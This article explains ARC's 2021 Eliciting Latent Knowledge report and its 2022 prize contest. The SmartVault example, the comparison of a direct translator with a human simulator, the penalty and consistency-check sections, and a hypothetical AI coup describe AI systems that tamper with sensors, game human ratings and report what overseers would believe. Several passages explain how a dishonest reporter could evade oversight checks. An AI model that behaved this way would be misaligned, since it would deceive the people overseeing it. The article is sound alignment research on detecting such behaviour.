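# The Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge and its 2022 prize contest

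## Why ARC chose eliciting latent knowledge as its central problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend. A model that predicts the world well may hold information in its internal state that never shows in its output. The problem is to train such a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it has the answer but the person asking cannot check it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, described the problem in a December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Early in 2022 it offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions, on terms set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*.

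Paul Christiano founded ARC after four years at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. TIME counts him among the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's rankings of a model's answers to train it towards answers people will rate highly. In *AMA*, an online question session in spring 2021, Christiano said he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical questions. He added that he would probably have left earlier if a colleague's exit had not left him managing the alignment team. He began running ARC in March 2021, according to his personal page, *AI alignment*, and announced it publicly on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021).

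ARC was small. The ELK report has three authors, one of whom, Ajeya Cotra, worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022.

ARC's subject was "intent alignment", and Christiano defined an intent-aligned system in an interview with Filan (2021) as one that is trying to do what we want it to do. On its current website, ARC gives the goal as training models to be "helpful and honest". Honesty matters more for ELK, and Christiano's default picture of failure in the interview helps explain why. He describes a slow drift in which people have less and less idea what is going on. He compares humanity to a very rich man whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who cannot find out what is happening on the ground or whom to hold accountable. He guessed that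 alignment failures make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If things go wrong this way, a reliable method for finding out what the machines' own models imply about the world would be very valuable.

### The vault

Christiano and colleagues base their account on a hypothetical security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has a camera and many actuators (devices, such as doors and robot arms, that act on the room). The owner can watch the room through the camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so the owner trains an AI to operate them.

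The core of this AI is a predictor. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes one whose forecast video gets a high rating.

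This loop searches for a good-looking video and never checks the diamond itself. An action sequence that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens produces such a video as surely as one that stops the thief. This is sensor tampering, which means taking actions that make the sensors show a good outcome whatever has really happened. Astral Codex Ten's plain-language retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera. It warns against reading this as a thief outwitting an AI, since the training selected only for high ratings, and the taped photograph earns them.

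Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras and other sensors is sensible, but they decline to rely on it because whether a given set of sensors can withstand a given search procedure is a matter of empirical luck. They also dislike the idea of owners adding sensor after sensor to protect a diamond from their own security system. A guard who goes in to check is just another sensor, since a capable enough system could incapacitate the guard and forge the report. Developers could refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody can understand, but if such systems prove very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

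ARC's alternative starts from the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because the thief is about to put up a screen. The predictor's computation must have taken the screen into account, unless the forecast was luck. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not define the word formally, but they list informal signs of knowledge. The main one is that some feature of the computation robustly tracks the fact, and the forecasts are accurate because of this tracking. Anybody can understand that the diamond is not in the room, even if they could never follow how it was removed.

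### Two reporters with one training score

To extract this knowledge, the owner adds a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tricks it tries are easy to spot, and people can label each case confidently. The owner then hopes the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

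To analyze what that training might produce, Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables and the probabilities linking them. Each net is a simple stand-in for a picture of the world. The predictor's net might have one variable for the contents of each position in space, while the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and converts the result into the human variable. It fears that the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

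Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the two behave like this:

| Case | What the camera shows | Correct human label available? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thief fails | Diamond | Yes: "yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief succeeds in plain view | Empty pedestal | Yes: "no" | "No" | "No" |
| The thief puts up a crude screen and its edge is visible | Diamond, with the edge of a screen | Yes: "no" | "No" | "No" |
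| The thief tampers so well that nobody could tell | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first three rows can supply training data. Write *D*(*x*) for the direct translator's answer in case *x*, *H*(*x*) for the human simulator's, and *y*(*x*) for the human label. On every training case *D*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) = *y*(*x*), so the two reporters have the same loss, or measure of error. Gradient descent adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, so the labels don't determine which of the two reporters it will produce.

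Mistakes in the labels make the problem harder. Suppose a trick fools the labellers in a fraction ε of the training cases, but the predictor correctly represents what happened. The human simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes and still scores perfectly, while the direct translator is marked wrong in those cases because it answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues set this complication aside because the problem looks hard enough to them even with perfect labels.

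ARC says that nobody has given a reason why training wouldn't produce the human simulator, though ARC does not claim that it would. If training did produce one, ARC argues, the consequences would be bad. The owner would ask whether the diamond is safe and hear that it is, and the search procedure could again favour tampering.

The problem also arises in systems without cameras, such as language models. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that answers a question about breaking a mirror with seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors tends to continue that way. Its developer can train it on answers that people have marked right or wrong. But "give the answer the marker believes" fits those marks at least as well as "give the true answer", and fits them better if any mark is mistaken.

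### Ontology mismatch

The difficulty of ELK comes from ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to describe the world and those humans use. In the vault example, translating between them meant looking up the diamond's coordinates and seeing which human category they fall in. If real predictors were like that, ELK might be easy, because researchers could perhaps find the one internal unit that tracks the diamond and read it off.

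Christiano and colleagues give several examples of how a model's concepts might differ from a person's. A model might compute with atoms where people think of solid objects. It might forecast the course of a society from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. They find the physics example useful to imagine but unlikely to happen. They worry more about a messier mismatch, in which the model's internal computation does not divide into anything a person would recognise as a concept. They thought the large language models of 2021 left this possibility open, because people who looked inside them could identify some structures but couldn't interpret a good deal of what they saw.

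The mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours makes the direct translator harder to learn, because it has to translate between them. The human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which is no harder to learn when the predictor's concepts are stranger. So if more capable predictors use stranger concepts, training could favor the human simulator, the wrong reporter, even more.

*ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the report, names this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty the report discusses. In the report itself, ARC also sees a second difficulty in predictors that contain goal-directed processes of their own, and says it does not know whether the mapping makes up 50% of the remaining problem or 5%. "Core" is therefore best read as the part ARC thought it should attack first. ARC does not claim to have discovered the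 problem. Other researchers had described much the same thing over the previous decade under names such as "ontology identification", and ARC presents its contribution as a sharper statement of the problem and of what makes it hard.

### What ARC hoped to gain

Christiano came to the problem through his earlier proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person with AI assistants repeatedly breaks a hard question into smaller parts until a human can evaluate each one directly. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to these schemes, and by 2021 he thought the most severe ones would remain even if the schemes worked as intended. The assistants help people understand more, but a predictor trained by gradient descent might still learn things that the assisted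 humans could work out only with far more computation.

Christiano also arrived at the problem through a more ominous concern, that training might produce a competent agent with aims of its own. One idea was to avoid training such an agent and instead give humans the knowledge it would have had. But if that knowledge comes as a world model built from unfamiliar concepts, they cannot tell whether a proposed action is dangerous, just as they cannot tell from the vault's camera whether the diamond is safe.

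The report uses a deliberately silly example to illustrate what a solution would allow. Developers train a system called Cakey on the ratings people give its cakes. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 out of 10 forever. ARC hoped instead to extract the knowledge Cakey would have acquired and translate it into terms people care about, such as whether anybody is alive. Humans with AI assistance would use the translation to score predicted futures, and developers would train a new system on those scores. The translation step is ELK, and Christiano and colleagues thought it held much of the difficulty of the plan. They also expected the scorers to need only mundane facts, because people who are safe and have room to grow wiser could take up the deep questions about value themselves.

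This case for ELK's importance is conditional. The authors call the surrounding ideas rough and grant that each step has many potential problems. The plan also would not remove the danger of a model that behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed. They see that problem as related to ELK, though, because both require a reason for training to settle on an honest model when a dishonest one has the same loss.

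ELK appealed to ARC partly because work on it could begin without a theory of human values, a definition of agency, or an account of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions. ARC also argued that even optimists needed the work. Some expected honest answers to generalise without much trouble, and theory could help them decide what to measure. Others expected to get by with weaker AI systems until those systems could help with alignment, and theory could help them judge how far to trust their methods. Nobody ARC had spoken to thought that the problem would arise in practice but that we could live with it unsolved. That would mean trusting an AI-built factory without being able to find out whether it was making weapons to kill us all.

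### Builder and breaker

ARC studied the problem on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the humans reason. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the method would produce the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must find a new case. Otherwise, the builder must find a new method. In the vault example, the builder proposes training on easy questions, and the breaker responds with the human simulator.

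A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and its own computation contains the information that shows the answer to be wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake and stealing the original qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft. The builder's honest system must also cost about as much to train and run as the ordinary one and predict about as well. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to skip the safe version.

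The breaker does not have to show that a counterexample is likely. If a predictor could work like a Bayes net, a method must cope with it, "regardless of how likely that is". ARC wants a method for which nobody can describe a counterexample, even after trying hard. Christiano and colleagues give two kinds of reason for such a strict rule. The first is that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. The second is practical. Two people can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures that worried ARC, so experiments could not yet settle whether a method would prevent them.

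Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that alignment theory lacks any such check against reality. ARC largely agreed, but argued that the game provides one because either player can demand that the other make a vague move precise. This does impose some rigor, though less than experiment or proof would, and ARC concedes in the report that whether a model "really knew" is ultimately a human judgment.

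A larger drawback, which the Alignment Research Center states on its website, is that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. In its report, the center defends its toy cases by arguing that a method that works on a messy real network should also work on a tidy one, and that mess is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. This argument is persuasive for methods meant to work on any predictor. It is weaker against a method that relies on some regularity in the networks people actually train, because the breaker can defeat that method by imagining a network without the regularity. Such a counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not how often it would.

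Christiano thought the strict version was worth attempting at even odds of success. In the 2021 question session, he put the chance of an algorithm that looks on paper like it should just work for aligning powerful systems at "50-50", and he described the people around him as more doubtful and glad to see him try. The ELK report puts his odds at perhaps 50% that the worst-case problem has a solution, and 25% that a year would bring enough progress to change the picture. None of the methods he and his co-authors had tried by then met the worst-case standard.

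## The December 2021 report: proposed training methods and how each fails

Most of the Alignment Research Center's report describes training methods that do not work. When ARC announced the report, it named these attempts as part of its main contribution. Some change the training data so that the human simulator gets answers wrong. Others leave the data unchanged and add a regularizer, a term in the training objective that favors one kind of solution over another.

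### Two Bayes nets

Christiano and colleagues place nearly all their counterexamples in a simplified world where the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. Each variable is a node, with arrows pointing to it from the nodes its value depends on. Drawing a random world from the net is easy, because one can start at the top and fill in each node in turn. But inference, working backwards from an observation to its probable causes, can take a great deal of computation.

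Here *v*₁ is the camera footage so far, *a* is the vault's actions, *v*₂ is the footage that follows, and *z* is everything else in the predictor's net. The predictor fixes *v*₁ and *a*, infers how likely each combination of values for the remaining nodes is, and outputs the probabilities for *v*₂. The people who label the training data see *v*₁, *a* and *v*₂ and use these to infer the values of the nodes *h* in their own net. They answer each question using the nodes in *h* that it concerns.

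The two reporters fill in *h* by different routes:

- The direct translator computes each human node from the predictor's nodes, *hᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*z*), where the function *fᵢ* locates that concept in the predictor's net.
- The human simulator ignores *z* and computes P_human(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂).

Any tampering behind the predictor's forecast appears somewhere in *z*, and a correct *fᵢ* will pick it up. ARC cannot say in general what makes *fᵢ* correct. The rough idea is that both nets correspond to the same reality, so a correct function translates the predictor's node into the human's node for the same real thing. The counterexamples only require cases where the right translation is obvious.

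The baseline method, which trains the reporter on questions people can answer confidently, fails because it could produce a human simulator. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes this as one case of a more general failure. When translation is complicated enough, it may be simpler for the reporter to work out answers from the predictor's inputs, and reasoning as a human would is just one way to do that. So a method that ruled out only the human simulator would not be enough.

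### Better training data

In the baseline, the labels come from people who see only the footage and the actions. One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more, a trusted person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan that exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

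The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human net, like an observer who patiently checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Because a human could still understand the operator's trick, this reporter matches the operator's label. It is wrong only when the predictor itself has missed the trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so no training case favors the translator any more. The two reporters give different answers later, when a strong AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator misses this attack because it depends on an idea that is not in the human net.

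The builder can then try to enlarge the human net. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results, and people could use what they learn to stage and label tricks that no one would have thought of unaided. Debate and amplification are possible ways to train such assistants safely. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone could hope and produce assistants that describe their findings honestly.

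Even then, the method may need too much computation. Gradient descent makes whatever changes to the predictor improve its forecasts, while people change their picture of the world only in ways they understand, so the two processes may need different amounts of computation to acquire the same knowledge. For example, the report suggests that training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC's rules allow only a little more computation than the predictor's own training, so people could reach the limit before they have learned everything the predictor knows. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed human possible within that limit. A builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything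 gradient descent can learn, but ARC did not see how to show this.

If gradient descent is so efficient, people could perhaps use it to improve their own understanding of the world. Imitative generalization is a speculative scheme for this. It searches over possible changes to the human net and learns to predict the forecasts that a person with AI assistance would make after adopting each one. It keeps the change that yields the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. The person then operates the vault and uses the improved net to label the results.

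Ontology mismatch is a problem for this method. The best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", or it may use those names for different things, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopted this net would predict the video very well but would not know how to label anything except the video.

ARC does not regard this as hopeless. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us the code, a computer to run it on and a program that turned the simulation into video of our own lives. Discovering the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But ARC wants a procedure by which people could recognise the right match for any net, and it does not have one. The builder is therefore roughly where the baseline left them, with an excellent predictor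 and no way to tell a translator from a simulator by their answers.

### Penalties on complexity and computing time

The remaining methods penalize a reporter based on how it computes its answers. Training minimizes *L* + *λR*, where *L* is the reporter's error on the training questions, *R* is the penalty and *λ* is the penalty's weight. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same *L*, so training favors the one with the smaller *R*.

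A penalty on complexity should favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human net and a method for doing inference in it, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that question needs a few definitions, but a simulator still needs most of the human net.

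But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, while the translator's grows with the distance between the two nets, with no obvious limit. For example, a translator might have to count the people in a room from a predictor's model of physics. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the definition of "person" may be fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields.

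Christiano and colleagues make this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules about their neighbours. The predictor represents every cell. The humans of this world see only total counts over blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they think in terms of objects that flicker, drift or stay still. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The complexity of the human theory of how objects behave grows more slowly, so with large enough objects the theory is simpler than the translator.

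The numbers below are invented to show how a penalty chooses between the reporters:

| What the penalty measures | Direct translator | Human simulator | Lower penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity, when the predictor's concepts are close to ours | 50 | 200 | Direct translator |
| Complexity, when the predictor's concepts are very strange | 1,000 | 200 | Human simulator |
| Computing time, when the human net is easy to reason with | 1,000 | 200 | Human simulator |
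| Computing time, when the human net is hard to reason with | 1,000 | 5,000 | Direct translator |

In the second row, with *λ* set to 0.1, the value in ARC's sample code, the penalty adds 100 to the translator's total and 20 to the simulator's. Training would favor the translator only if its error on the training questions were more than 80 lower than the simulator's, and it is not lower at all. Changing *λ* changes the size of the gap but never reverses it. The penalty does harm in this case because it makes training favor the bad reporter, whereas without it nobody could say which reporter training would find.

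Penalizing computation time is more promising than penalizing complexity. The human simulator must do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up the answer because the predictor has already done the inference in its own net. In a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, the lookup could itself take a long time, but the advantage of reusing the predictor's inference might grow as predictors get larger, which would put us in the last row of the table.

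The breaker needs the third row to be possible. Exact inference about the real world is certainly hard, since no feasible computer can solve the inference problem posed by an encrypted message. But such a problem helps the builder only if the translator can answer it, and encryption may well defeat both the translator and the simulator. The builder needs training questions that the translator can answer with little computation and the simulator can answer only with a lot, with no other shortcut that would save the simulator more time. ARC could neither produce such a dataset nor rule one out, and left the idea for further research.

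### Penalties on what the reporter reads

Another method relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor has to work out what happens in the room before it can forecast the footage, so the forecast is the most "downstream" part of its computation. The human simulator needs that forecast, but the direct translator does not. ARC therefore considers penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the parts of the predictor that it reads. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

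Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show.

What people will believe is sometimes settled before what is true. For example, a careful robber might first fix the camera so that it will show the diamond forever, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. When he tampers with the camera, it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. An honest reporter can't answer until it has determined whether the diamond will stay, while a dishonest one can answer "Yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will stay or people will believe that it stays, so it uses less computation. If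 this shortcut ever saves time during training, training can produce a reporter that uses it.

ARC suggests another penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. A translator depends closely on its particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, so it would produce gibberish if somebody rearranged the predictor's net. The human simulator, however, would still give plausible answers with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

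The parameters that define a translator can also help describe the predictor, much as a dictionary between two languages contains information about both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor takes 10,000 units to describe. A translator of 1,000 units that makes 1,500 units of that description unnecessary brings the total to 9,500. A simulator of 200 units that makes none of it unnecessary brings the total to 10,200, so the method favors the translator even though it is five times as complex.

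A bad reporter can get around the penalty by storing a description of one predictor, spot-checking the real predictor against it, and giving nonsensical answers if they don't match. It then works with exactly one predictor, which earns the best possible score under the penalty. The stored description must be long if the predictor is complicated, but a predictor with an enormous net can still be simple to describe, because a few laws of physics can govern any number of atoms. If the description takes only 300 units, the translator can save at most 300, so its total cannot fall below 1,000. The simulator takes 500 units including the stored description, which saves the 300 otherwise needed to describe the predictor, so its total is 500.

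A real predictor would also have to represent the world's starting state, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that representation cannot be simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the method work, because a human simulator describes the human part of the world as well as a translator does. But they do not consider the question completely settled. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after the contest, the counterexample to this penalty is still the reporter that first tests the predictor.

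### Consistency checks

The methods so far evaluate a reporter on one situation at a time. A human simulator gives the most convincing account it can of each situation, and these accounts may be inconsistent with one another. For instance, it might report tampering in one case and deny it in an almost identical case where the tampering was slightly better hidden.

Christiano and colleagues give a subtler numerical example. A vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. An innocent-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeated access to one location in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor assigns tampering a 49% probability, so the diamond looks safe about 50% of the time. People notice the feature but miss its significance, so they still put the chance of tampering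 at 1% and expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time.

The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. It reports both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected for independent events. The human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor and explains it as a human would, half the time by tampering and half the time by a successful defence, so it gives each a 25% chance. Independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time, but the simulator almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Training could penalize this strong negative correlation, which is a sign that the reporter is explaining the video rather than translating the predictor's beliefs.

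The hope is that a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of situations that it cannot anticipate. Similarly, in the theory of computation, a verifier who questions two provers separately can check far harder claims than one who questions a single prover, because neither prover knows what the other has been asked.

Even so, ARC suspects that a reporter can usually pass such checks without being honest. Consistency alone does not establish truth, which is why we also prefer simpler theories when several fit the evidence. In the numerical example, the bad reporter can start from the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that would seem suspicious, and push them the other way while leaving the forecast footage unchanged. Choosing the right direction requires identifying where human beliefs are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would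 take a lot of computation, but a much smaller model might find the same errors. If the human net has *N* nodes and the predictor's has 10¹² × *N*, a model of 2*N* nodes might be enough.

ARC describes this last argument as far from watertight, and it did not conclude that the problem was insoluble. Its researchers first thought the hard part was finding any training objective that would favor the translator. After several of their methods handled the simplest version of the human simulator, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

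ARC was most excited about examining the reason a reporter's answers are consistent, though this was also among its vaguest proposals. Suppose the predictor has one neuron for "diamond in the room at minute 10" and another for minute 11, with a strong connection between them. This connection explains why a translator says that diamonds tend to stay put. A human simulator says the same thing because it searches for stories that people find consistent. If training could take account of these different reasons, it might separate the two reporters. ARC admitted that it had no good answer to what a reason is.

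### Objections and replies

The most natural objection is that the counterexamples may never occur. Nobody expects a trained network to be a tidy Bayes net, let alone one a trillion times the size of a human's, but a builder must abandon any method that would fail on such a network. Some readers thought it would make more sense to rank methods by how much each reduces the chance of disaster, so that even a reduction of two percentage points would count.

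Christiano and colleagues reply that their test case is more realistic than it looks. They think a real predictor would probably use something like Bayes net inference for some of its work, and its messiness might only delay a method's failure. As a caricature, a method that fails on a pure Bayes net with 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy network until the network reached 10¹² parameters. They also suggest that the worst case could be easier to work on than the realistic one, because it rules out most candidate methods early.

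ARC would still use the failed methods if it were given a powerful AI tomorrow. It would train many reporters with different penalties, data and architectures, and treat an action as suspect if even one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will most likely fail by saying what a human would say, so even a single alarming answer deserves attention. This no longer holds if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another.

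This plan is sensible, and it is a partial concession to the critics because it makes use of methods that only sometimes work. But it still needs at least one honest reporter, and if the predictor's concepts are strange enough, penalties on complexity and computing time could push many members of the ensemble towards the human simulator at once.

A second objection is that, even granting the worst case, ELK omits the hardest parts of alignment. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this criticism in a 2022 survey of research proposals. He uses "hard bit" to mean a moment when an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not, which is likely to break many of its earlier safety properties. A reporter that had been honest until then could fail when people most needed it.

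Christiano replied that Soares seemed to be saying either that ELK might be impossible to solve, or that a model may build up knowledge by some process other than gradient descent and the reporter must then follow that process. Beyond that, he found the argument too vague to be useful, though he acknowledged that Soares could reasonably say the same of ARC's hopes for solving ELK.

An appendix to the 2021 report had already considered the possibility that a model acquires knowledge through its own internal learning. A predictor might train a small model during a computation, for example to simulate the objects in front of it more quickly. The reporter would then need to solve a miniature version of ELK for that inner model, but it could just as well learn to train an inner human simulator. Christiano and colleagues had some tentative ideas for preventing this, such as identifying the inner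 learner and letting people apply ELK to it directly, but they thought it made little sense to pursue these before solving the simpler problem. They also expected that their practical plan "would almost certainly break down" for large enough models of this kind. Soares was therefore criticizing a weakness that ARC had acknowledged, and they disagreed largely about whether to work on it first.

ELK also leaves out subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement for you, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Looking back, you find nothing wrong. A reporter that only answers plain questions about the world would not flag the advertisement, because you lack the concepts to ask what it did. ARC's tentative answer is to compare many futures that look equally good to you beforehand, each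 with a different advertisement. If you care about paperclips in only one of them, your opinion in that future should get little weight. ARC says this approach needs much more work and requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may also be a hard problem.

Others doubt that training a reporter is necessary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, might be able to read the answer directly from the network. Christiano and colleagues agree that this could work if a single neuron represented the diamond. Researchers would have to check that the neuron did not represent "a human thinks there is a diamond" instead, but its connections to other neurons might settle this.

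Interpretation is hardest when "diamond" corresponds to an enormous function of the whole network, possibly more complicated than the network itself. An interpreter can then find almost any structure they look for, including one they have effectively invented. To decide which interpretation is right, they need the same kinds of consistency checks and regularizers discussed earlier, such as checking that interpretations of different parts agree or preferring interpretations that add less of their own. If interpretability researchers could state rules that always worked, ARC could use them to train a reporter and would solve its own problem too.

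This reply is weaker if the networks people actually build represent the important facts in a few legible places. Interpretability would then be enough in practice, even with the worst-case problem unsolved. ARC thought this was plausible, but in 2021 it did not think it knew enough to be confident.

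## The prize contest of January and February 2022: rules, judging and awards

By the end of 2021 ARC had a list of failed training methods but believed it had explored only a small fraction of the possible methods. It thought many others could contribute, so in the first week of January 2022 it opened a contest for new methods, with a deadline of 15 February. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires" for an organization that then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

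*Prizes for ELK proposals* states a milder version of the same aim, to support people while they learned enough about the problem to start contributing. This aim matters when judging what ARC got for its money, because when an entrant independently reaches an idea that ARC has already tried and broken, ARC learns something about the entrant but nothing about ELK.

### What a proposal had to do

Each entry was the builder's move in ARC's builder-breaker game. To win a prize, it had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. It did not have to solve the problem. Karnofsky presented this as the contest's attraction, because an entrant only had to find one plausible move, even if it ultimately failed.

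ARC promised $5,000 to any proposal that it thought cleared this bar, with no limit on the number of winners. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas that it had already considered, entries that clarified some aspect of the problem, and proposals that came with a new counterexample. An entrant could therefore win money by finding a new way to break their own proposal.

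A proposal can clear the bar by adding a feature that no listed counterexample covers, without being any closer to a solution. This weakness would be serious in a contest meant to buy a solution, but it matters less in a search for researchers, because it is hard to get past the whole list without understanding why the earlier methods failed.

ARC also reserved the right to make the requirements stricter during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, it might post the idea with a counterexample that later entries would also have to address. People could submit any number of proposals, but ARC would not pay separately for each and guaranteed only the prize that their best single entry would have earned. Anyone unsure about an idea could email an outline and, if ARC had time, get a short verdict such as "This might qualify", with the points they still had to address.

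### The world every entry had to survive

ARC listed nine features of a possible world that make ELK especially hard. Entrants had to submit a proposal that worked in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. The features fall into three groups.

**Gaps in complexity.** The direct translation between the predictor's net and the human net can be arbitrarily complex. The human net is simpler than the predictor's net by any margin the breaker chooses, yet the predictor's net also has a short description that is simpler than the human net, again by any margin. Both can hold because a short rule can generate an enormous net, as with the laws of physics. With invented numbers, the predictor's net might have 10¹² nodes and a generating rule of 300 units, while the human net takes 5,000 units to describe and the translation takes 50,000.

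A translator can need far more computation than a human simulator. The predictor's net can be arbitrarily large, and a single node of the human net depends on a constant fraction of it. If the fraction is 1%, a translator has to read 10 million nodes in a net of a billion, and 10 billion in a net of a trillion. The human simulator can match the translator's answers with inference that takes little computation, and no human questioner can think of a question that would force it to do anything harder. ARC left open, as it had in its report, whether the designer of a training method could find a trick for generating hard questions. The breaker may also assume, as in the case of the careful robber, that a model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it has computed what is true.

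For some sequences of actions, the predictor correctly expects tampering, but people see nothing suspicious. Afterwards, there may be no further action that reveals it. For example, the tampering may have replaced the camera and actuators' connection to the world with a convincing simulation, so a later inspection would find nothing wrong. Undetectable tampering need not resemble the detectable kind in any way that people can understand, and its early steps may be useless for detectable tampering. A reporter that has learned to recognise crude tampering may therefore miss sophisticated tampering.

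Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center had published a post that restated proposals by several people, including David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, and gave counterexamples to them. When it opened the contest, it retroactively paid Dalrymple $5,000, Kumar $3,000, Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000. It also added the relevant counterexamples to the list so that new entrants could not win with the same ideas.

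Dalrymple suggested that ARC give 25% of his $5,000 prize to Scott Viteri, and believed that it did. In a comment on the forum copy of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He calculated the 25% from this estimate using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each contributor the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, and adds ½ if it comes after Dalrymple, because it raises the chance of the idea from ½ to 1. The average is ¼, or $1,250.

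### ARC's hint about data

ARC told entrants that it suspected better training data would not be enough, and that they would probably need to "open up the black box" and add a term to the training objective that depended on the model's structure as well as its behavior. This follows from the failures described in ARC's report, where a better simulator could always match the labels given by better-informed people.

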